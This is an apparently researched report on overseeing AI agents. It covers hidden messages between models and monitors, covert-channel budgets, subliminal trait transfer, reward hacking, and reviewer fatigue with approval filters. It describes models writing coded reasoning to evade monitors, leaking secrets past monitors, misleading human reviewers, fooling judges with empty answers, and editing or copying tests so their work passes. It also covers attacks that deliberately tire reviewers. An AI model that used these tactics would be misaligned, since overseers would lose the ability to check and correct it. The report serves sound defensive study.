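Both readers attempt the same task with and without the message. Each reader's gain is the usable information introduced earlier, measured here as the improvement in accuracy. The steganographic gap is the difference:

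gap = gain of the receiver − gain of the sentinel.

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the share of the useful content that the sentinel cannot use:

normalised gap = 1 − (gain of the sentinel / gain of the receiver).

In one experiment, models tracked whether a coin was showing heads or tails, and some were trained to reason in private code words. Reading the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points, but it raised the accuracy of a sentinel (a monitor) that knew half the code words by only 37 points. The gap was 15 points, or 29% of the receiver's gain. It was 92% for a sentinel that knew none of the code words and about zero for an exact copy of the receiver.

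The measure behaved as expected in other tests. The normalised gap rose steadily from zero to one as the researchers enciphered more of the reasoning text before showing it to the sentinel. It also rose as a version of GPT-4.1 received more training in writing coded reasoning. Giving the sentinel more time to think narrowed the gap, because the sentinel worked out the code more often.

They also used the gap to train a better paraphraser. They rewarded it for rewriting text so that the sentinel could use it, and penalized it if the receiver's answer changed. On the coin task, this nearly closed the gap. Such a paraphraser translates the hidden content into a form a reviewer can read, instead of removing it.

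A message can be harmful even when the gap is near zero. In another loan experiment, a model learned to write more favourably about applicants from one group than from another. The receiver and the sentinel both predicted the loan decision with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Any capable model could detect the bias, but a busy loan officer might not have noticed the tone. Anwar and colleagues suggest using people, or models that approximate human understanding, as the sentinel if the aim is to find content that people can't read.

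An auditor who chooses the wrong task can also miss a hidden message entirely. In a test with a cipher that left numbers readable, the gap was close to zero when the readers had to solve maths problems. With the same cipher, the gap was large when they had to find remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. The method also misses messages whose effects come after the test ends, and a receiver that suspects an audit may deliberately do badly. A positive gap can also have an innocent cause, because the sentinel may just be less capable, but comparing several sentinels helps with this.

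Unlike the capacity bound, the gap depends on the usefulness of the hidden content, not its length. One bit indicating to another agent whether a reviewer is on duty could produce a larger gap than a page of trivia.

### A budget for hidden bits

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some current agents can pass confidential information to each other in messages that a monitor has approved, even when told to keep it secret. Limiting an agent to approved recipients and scanning its messages for forbidden content may therefore not be enough to prevent leaks.

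*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes giving an agent a budget of hidden bits for each destination. Software at the point where messages leave the system keeps a balance for each destination, which refills at a set rate up to a ceiling. The software estimates how many bits a message could hide and deducts them from the balance. If the balance is too low, it delays or cancels the message.

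Suppose the balance for the manufacturer's bank has a ceiling of 100 bits and refills by ten bits a day. Each payment record uses 6.5 bits if the agent can choose its date, so the agent can send 15 records at once and then about three every two days. The limit would soon delay the company's payments. If the company always pays on the due date, the records use no bits and are never delayed. Such a budget would give designers a reason to remove choices that serve no purpose.

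Metere's system also puts structured fields in a fixed order, replaces equivalent phrases with a standard one and can have another model rephrase the text. To measure what gets through, Metere hides known bits in test messages and calculates the mutual information between those bits and the ones a decoder recovers, which is zero if the decoder does no better than guessing. In tests with 15 hiding methods for text, images and sound, the system reduced the hidden channel's remaining capacity to zero except in one case involving images, where it could only limit the capacity because removing it would have ruined the pictures.

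Metere works for Enclawed, the company whose address appears on the paper, and wrote both the defence and the methods used to test it. A result of zero therefore covers only those 15 methods. The budget is similarly limited, because the software deducts only the bits it can estimate. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the system lets the text through without rephrasing it. Each destination also has its own balance, so an agent that writes to ten cooperating recipients has ten budgets. Metere accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, since an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. The aim is to measure the rate of leakage and keep it too low to be useful.

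### Traits passed on through numbers

A model in training may also pick up hidden information. In experiments published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

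A list of random three-digit numbers is a permissive format, though it looks plain. Each number has almost ten bits of freedom, and no visible meaning restricts the choice, so by the capacity bound nearly all of those bits are available for hidden information. No reviewer could find the word "cat" in the numbers, because the trait shows up only as slight shifts in how often the teacher picks certain ones. Nobody told the teacher to hide anything.

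Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued in June that the effect comes from one method of training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. Nief and colleagues trained students at many ranks and found that preferences transferred most strongly at intermediate ones. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights directly, the effect disappeared.

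The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. Without training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. At rank 256, it mentioned them in only 22.0% of answers even with the matching prompt.

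This is good evidence that the effect is fragile in the open models they studied, but the implications for the commercial models in the original experiments are less clear. Cloud and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service adjusts the weights.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, October 2026) shows that the effect extends beyond a single preference. Zhao and Zhong tested five open models on outputs including numbers, chemical symbols, maths solutions and computer code. They measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. A developer who tests a student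 only for the teacher's known trait could miss a larger change in a related one.

Zhao and Zhong trained every student with LoRA at rank 8, so their results don't show whether the effect needs LoRA. They found the effect in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found nothing. The difference may come from what each study measured, since a probability can rise noticeably before it changes the answers a model gives. In both studies the teacher and the student started from the same model, and the results may not carry over when they start from different models.

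If the manufacturer trained a new payment agent on the old agent's records, the new agent could pick up a trait from the old one, and reading the records would probably not reveal it. The old agent could not pass on a trait through fields that software copies from invoices, unless it also chose which records to include. The manufacturer should also test the new agent with the system prompt used in its training, because a trait that appears under that prompt may not appear under another.

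## How the range of allowed outputs affects reward hacking

The new payment agent could also learn bad behaviour from its reward, the score that training is meant to raise. Suppose the manufacturer trains the agent by trial and error and gives it a point for every invoice that brings no complaint from a supplier within 30 days. The company wants the right supplier to receive the right amount once, but complaints are easier to count than correct payments. The points are the proxy reward, and how well the payments serve the company is the true reward. Reward hacking happens when the agent learns behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one.

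An agent that can send emails might learn to ask suppliers to wait two months before complaining. An agent that can only approve or hold invoices can't do that, but it might learn to approve every invoice, including duplicates, because suppliers who are paid twice seldom complain. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of AI systems doing things their developers had not expected, and warn that trial-and-error training is exceptionally prone to finding such loopholes.

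The email example suggests the hypothesis that the more outputs a system can produce, the more likely it is that at least one earns a high score despite being a bad output. Similarly, a longer list of possible messages is more likely to include a harmful one. But the system still has to learn the hack during training, and the duplicate invoices example shows that reward hacking is possible even with only two buttons.

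### Finer control in a traffic simulation

In the most direct early test, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated environments with nine proxy rewards. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten commutes and the proxy was average speed. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed traffic. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

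Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the agent could control a car. The agent chose an acceleration, and the software rounded it to the nearest multiple of a fixed step size. If accelerations ran from −3 to 3, for example, a step of 1 would allow seven values (2.8 bits) and a step of 0.1 would allow 61 (5.9 bits). With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell.

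This supports the hypothesis, but it comes from one environment at one model size, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The proxy score also stayed flat, although an agent that had become better at exploiting the proxy should have scored higher on it. Perhaps many ways of driving scored about equally well on the proxy, and finer control led training to ones with lower true reward. Finer steps can also make learning harder. In *Subwords as Skills* (2023), which involved no gap between proxy and true reward, finer steps improved a simulated hopping robot's performance up to a point and then hurt it. This explanation fits the traffic result less well, because a general failure to learn would probably have lowered the proxy score too.

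In the other environments, the number of actions was a poor predictor of reward hacking. Each day, an agent managing an epidemic could only tighten restrictions, relax them or leave them alone. When the proxy ignored political cost, larger models still hacked it by imposing restrictions before the public could see any need for them. Each three-way choice is worth 1.6 bits, but 200 days of choices add up to 317 bits. In a video game with 18 actions, larger models did not lower the true reward under either of two proxies, although some agents exploited a bug that froze their plane safely at the start. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, some with only two to four actions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward dropped as training pursued the proxy.

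### When a proxy is safe to pursue

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when pursuing one reward could never reduce another. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in every situation, and it may be stochastic, meaning that it chooses at random with set probabilities. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average totals that a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

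J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

The main theorem of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. By this standard, no proxy that usefully simplifies the true reward is completely safe.

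To see why randomness matters, suppose the payment agent can handle doubtful invoices in three ways, and the proxy is the number of phone calls to suppliers.

| Treatment of a doubtful invoice | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Phone the supplier, then pay or refuse | 1 | 2 |
| Hold the payment | 0 | 1 |
| Pay without checking | 0 | 0 |

If the agent must treat all doubtful invoices alike, it can hold every payment, phone about every invoice, or pay them all without checking. No switch between these three policies raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the agent may choose at random, it can phone about 40% of the time and pay without checking the other 60%. This mixture earns 0.4 on the proxy and 0.8 on the true reward, while holding every payment earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Training that moves the agent from holding payments to the mixture therefore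 raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into one that ranks some pair of policies the opposite way. The two policies must tie before their ranking reverses, and a reward that ties them no longer distinguishes between them but does not reverse their order. The phone-call proxy ties holding and paying unchecked in this way. The proof shows only that such a proxy exists, and a company may well have chosen a different proxy.

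An agent with only a few possible actions can still have infinitely many policies. An agent with two buttons, for example, can press each with any probability between zero and one. The theorem already assumes a finite number of actions, and it applies even to an agent that makes a fixed choice 99% of the time if the agent can vary the remaining 1%. To make the set of policies finite, designers would have to remove the randomness or make the agent pick from a list of complete procedures.

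Narrowing the reward can favor worse behavior if the range of allowed actions stays broad. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth twice as much to the owner. The robot can neglect the rooms that the reward leaves out. If it can work only in the attic, leaving the other rooms out of the reward does no harm.

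Removing policies cannot create a new conflict between two rewards, because every remaining pair of policies was there before. But it can remove the good policies. Without a phone, the payment agent gets zero proxy reward whatever it does, so training does not favor holding a doubtful payment over paying it.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never encounter that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard "clearly too restrictive" and argues that behavior should count as hacking only when the true reward falls below some threshold. The theorem is best read as ruling out a guarantee against hacking. Experiments are needed to show how often hacking happens.

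### The part of the output that earns the reward

For language models, the width of the whole output can matter less than the width of the part that affects the score. A model in training may write thousands of words about a maths problem, but if a program checks only a final number between 0 and 999, only ten bits affect the reward. When a person or another model judges the whole response, any word could affect the reward.

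*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training of the second kind affects the people who check the results. The models either answered two-choice questions about long passages, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote computer programs. Human judgement was too expensive to use in training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

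| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; a model of how people judge such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the reviewers' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%, though the models had barely become more accurate. Training made the arguments more consistent and the invented evidence more believable, which added to the persuasive power that explanations already have. It also made the programs harder to read, which pushed the students towards writing quick tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the reviewer's first test.

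Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with the true reward. For the questions, this reward depended only on whether the model's choice, one bit of its output, was right. The models still wrote arguments, but these did not affect the reward. The rate at which reviewers accepted wrong outputs rose much less than before, and reviewers often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. Training therefore need not make a wide report channel more misleading if most of the channel does not affect the reward.

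The result for programs also shows that rule-based checking is not enough. Two simple tests provide an exact, automatic check, but they cover very little of what a program does.

### Rule-based and model-based checkers

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers it rejects. If the mistakes are random, the strength of the training signal shrinks by the factor

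J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

At J = 0 the reward contains no information about whether an answer is right, and below zero it favours wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a comparison of a rule-based checker and a language model on one set of maths problems. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, giving a J of about 0.90. The language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, giving a J of about 0.50.

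Rule-based checkers do worse when right answers can take many forms. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common rule-based checkers on maths answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average. A rule may reject "180 minutes" because the answer key has "3 hours". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. Narrowing the output to a fixed format could prevent many of these rejections and so make the reward more accurate. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker becomes much more important when answers are more complicated than a number.

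A model-based checker can fail much worse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a model they were training stopped solving problems and began to answer with phrases such as "Thought process:". The judge, another language model, had the right answer and only had to check whether the response matched it, but it kept accepting these phrases. The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of problems, using ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution".

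| Judge | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Small judge retrained to reject empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These responses are as short as an output can be, so a length limit would not have stopped them, but a schema that allowed only a number would have excluded all ten. A wrong number can still pass a flawed checker, however. Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the right answer is at least 10,000, so it would accept €48,201 for the Halden Steel invoice.

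On ordinary answers, the same judges were much more accurate than rules. In a standard test of checkers, GPT-4o was right 94.2% of the time and a widely used rule-based program was right 67.0% of the time. Huang and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by having a small model recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. A model trained with this combination averaged 57.3 on six maths tests, compared with 55.0 for one trained with rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small checker, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But when they used it in training, the reward it gave rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the true reward, as estimated by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single bracket or with gibberish.

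The width of the checker's output may also matter. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, and it accepted 35% of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as a claim to be correct. A checker that gave its verdict directly accepted 0.2% of these, and its reward stayed close to the true reward throughout training. Free-form reasoning may give a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict, but the direct checker was also twice as large and trained differently. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they let judges reason and took the majority of five verdicts. Acceptance of empty responses rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for a small judge and fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for a large one.

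Changing the judge's input had a clearer effect. Removing the original question, so that the large judge compared only the response with the right answer, cut its acceptance of empty responses on one set of maths problems from 78.7% to 2.8%. This works only where the comparison makes sense without the question.

### Errors that training can find

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the number of mistakes a checker makes matters less than whether the model can learn to cause them. In one study they review, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the checker made one predictable mistake, accepting any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

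The damage in those experiments depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model already produced it before training. This narrows the original hypothesis. A wide interface allows more hacks, but training can strengthen only the ones that the model happens to produce. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that the model doesn't need to see how the checker works, because repeated rewards are enough to strengthen a hack.

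Some wide outputs have been fairly safe for this reason. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model to write programs against incomplete tests. Mistakes in the tests inflated the reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted did not grow over 800 steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts findings like this, where the model could already produce its hacks before training, with others where training greatly amplifies them. None of these studies varies the range of outputs while holding the task and the checker fixed, so they can't show how much width contributes by itself.

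### Right answers for the wrong reason

Narrow answers also make guessing pay. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of its questions and guesses the rest from N equally likely options. The share of its right answers that are guesses is

(1 − k) / (kN + 1 − k).

If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, a quarter of its right answers are lucky guesses when the options are yes and no, but fewer than one in a thousand are when there are 1,000 options. The checker rewards a lucky guess and a known answer equally (in Mahran's terms, both fall into one cell), and training strengthens whatever reasoning came before the rewarded answer.

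*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested checkers in a setting where software could determine both the right decision and the right reasons for it. A checker that looked only at the decision chose wrongly between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

A slightly wider output can expose a hack. In puzzles described by *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model sees labelled examples and must infer the general rule behind them. Trained models often skip the rule and list the label of each example. The checker tests only the labels, so it accepts these lists as well as real rules, and Gupta and Joshi report that one model gave such lists on up to 74% of hard tasks. Anyone who reads a list can see that it contains no rule. If the interface carried only the labels, an overseer could not tell whether the model had stated a rule or listed the labels.

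Even a wide output from a coding agent may not reveal reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes agents that were supposed to fix a bug but downloaded the published fix instead. The resulting code can be good and passes the tests, so overseers can detect the copying only from the record of commands or the agent's reasoning text. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that agents retrieved existing solutions in 4.32% of runs, and that 72.34% of those runs passed, well above the baseline.

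Developers can block many of these hacks by limiting the actions an agent can take, without limiting the answers it can give. After agents fetched the original source code, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) limited network access to a short list of approved services. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately let models edit the tests that graded them, and the models learned to replace the checks with lines that always passed. Gupta and Joshi report that one small model with such access hacked in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Changing how training treated the model's internal signs of hacking cut the hacking rate to 24.9%, but the paper notes that it is generally simpler not to let an agent edit its tests.

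Agents can still look for answers on the machine they are using. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies agents that have no network and can only read files. It records every command, result and permission decision so that researchers can find such hacks. A lucky guess on a yes/no question would leave no trace in this record.

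## Reviewer workload and the attention each interface demands

A record of every command, result and permission decision can be complete and still go unread, because reading it takes time. A reviewer's workload is

number of items × effort per item.

Narrow interfaces tend to produce many items that take seconds to read, such as prompts to allow or deny one command, while wide interfaces produce fewer items that take minutes, such as a plan for a whole task or a finished piece of software.

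The approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the time and effort the extra reading takes. People took about twice as long with the screen organised by consequence as with a short description (33.2 seconds against 16.3) and found the work harder (43 out of 100 on a standard workload questionnaire, against 27). They also stopped 76% of unsafe requests, compared with 45% with the short description.

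Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and the reviewer has one hour. With the short description, the reviewer gets through all 200 in 54 minutes and stops 45% of the unsafe ones. With the consequence screen, the reviewer gets through only 108 in the hour. If the reviewer picks these at random and the rest go through unseen, the overall catch rate is about 41%, slightly lower than with the short description, even though the reviewer catches a larger share of the unsafe requests they see. If software could steer three quarters of the unsafe requests into the 108, the rate would rise to 57%.

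### Vigilance, rare targets and automation bias

This arithmetic assumes that a reviewer is as alert at the end of the hour as at the start. Psychologists have doubted that since the Second World War, when radar observers on British aircraft missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he reported experiments with a simulated radar display, the Clock Test. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research that followed, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In most later experiments, this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

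People also detect fewer signals when ordinary events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. The results for complicated tasks are mixed. People who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal, but in other experiments, people who watched 6 to 36 sources declined little over several hours, though they still missed signals. So it is unclear whether slow, demanding items such as plans tire a reviewer as quickly as a stream of simple prompts.

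Much of the decline in detection during a long watch comes from people becoming less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are. Their eyesight and judgement may be as good as before. A reviewer who has just approved a hundred good payments could similarly start to demand stronger evidence before rejecting one. Rest may at least help when responses have slowed. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which people responded more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption.

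Rarity also makes people miss targets when they don't have to keep watch for long. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

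Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff. Researchers have tried to reduce it by making people respond more slowly or search in pairs, among other things. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven such changes helped. That change, inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, also increased false alarms. A finance department could copy the method by adding fake wrong payments to the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed, but the reviewers would probably hold more good payments too.

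Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem that the aid didn't flag, or to follow a recommendation that their other instruments contradict. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers without it did better. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) adds that the volunteers were 80 students, so the result may not fully apply to trained pilots.

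All three effects can apply to approval prompts. The prompts arrive for hours, few of them are dangerous, and the agent asking for permission is usually right. Developers use the term approval fatigue for what results, when people keep approving but stop checking what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* links it to an older argument that operators who come to rely on automation lose the skills and awareness they need to intervene.

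### One dangerous command in a stream of prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest direct test of approval fatigue. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an AI model that checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. If the tester approved it, the original command ran instead.

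The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

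Adding the human checks to the filter would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%, with 943 commands stopped in total. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the filter blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

The testers also got worse over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's rate stayed flat. The fall is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

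The study has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm anything they owned, and they might have guarded their own projects more carefully. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't tell how well they distinguished good commands from bad ones.

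Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the AI took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was serious enough to affect a live system. This supports the experiment's result, but people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

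Users often avoid the prompts altogether. According to Zhong and colleagues, some turn them off to avoid answering hundreds per session. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything that runs through Python or a similar program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

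### Whether the filter should ask or block

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains how the filter works. Software first lets through actions it treats as low-risk, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A model then gives a one-word verdict on each remaining action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is "block", the model reconsiders the action, reasoning in text before it decides. On 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, the first check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

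The filter reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the filter, as one-sided explanations can persuade human readers. It left out the results because they can contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the engineers tried including both, the filter did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

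The filter still missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" code as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic writes that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the filter is arguably a step backwards.

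Developers can have such a filter block actions or forward them to a person. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The filter flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who sees only the flagged actions stays alert and stops 17% of the dangerous ones, while a reviewer who sees everything gets tired and stops 5%.

| Arrangement | Prompts | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions the filter blocks |
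|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees everything | 10,000 | 0.5 of 10 (5%) | 0 |
| The filter forwards flagged actions to the reviewer | 49 | 1.5 of 10 (15%) | 0 |
| The filter blocks flagged actions | 0 | 8.9 of 10 (89%) | 40 |

Forwarding triples the catch rate (0.89 × 0.17 is about 0.15) and removes more than 99% of the prompts, but the reviewer then approves most of the dangerous actions the filter found. Blocking is far safer here, though it also stops 40 harmless actions that the agent has to do some other way.

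However, the reviewer may do better than 17%. About 18% of the forwarded actions are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions, so the rare-target effect should be weaker. With only 49 prompts, the reviewer could also examine more evidence about each. At the speed of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, reading 49 consequence screens would take 27 minutes. If the reviewer also matched their catch rate of 76%, forwarding would stop 67% of the dangerous actions, and the reviewer would let most of the 40 harmless ones go ahead. Forwarding could then make sense for work where wrongly blocking an action causes major problems.

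Claude Code combines the two arrangements. When the filter blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A wrong block therefore usually leads to one retry, and a person gets involved when the agent is blocked repeatedly.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

In June 2026, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when each request makes the reviewer less reliable. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, and a guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score go to the reviewer, and the rest run automatically. If the reviewer has already handled ℓ actions, their chance of stopping the next dangerous one is

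r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, catches 80% of the dangerous ones after 35, and is down to 20% after 65.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
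| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer too few actions lets the guard's mistakes through, but sending too many wears the reviewer out. Under the formula, once the reviewer is past capacity, each extra prompt lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by two percentage points. If ten dangerous actions are still to come, an extra prompt reduces the expected number of catches among them by 0.2. At a reliability of 80%, the prompt is therefore worth sending only if its action is more than 25% likely to be dangerous.

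These results follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured. By Turan's labels, two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, a far higher share than a real reviewer would see. The model's reviewer also starts perfect and never drops below 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers began at about 17%. The direction of the effect matches the testers' decline, but the percentages in the table are probably much higher than real reviewers would achieve.

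Even the labels are debatable. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45. A company that adopts the cautious standard would give its human reviewers many more prompts.

An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that forwards 88% of routine actions lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that forwards 26% starts to fail only after about 100. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue and attacks that show reviewers a harmless-looking summary.

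### Fewer prompts from rules written in advance

Yan's August 2026 trial provides some evidence that fatigue is not the whole problem. If it were, people who saw fewer prompts should make better decisions about each one. Some participants were asked to approve every action, some saw only the actions an AI model had not already allowed, and some set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance.

| Design | Average prompts | Average time spent | Overreaching actions blocked |
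|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 60% |
| An AI model screens actions first | 10.0 | 120 s | 54% |
| Users write rules first | 10.9 | 129 s | 40% |

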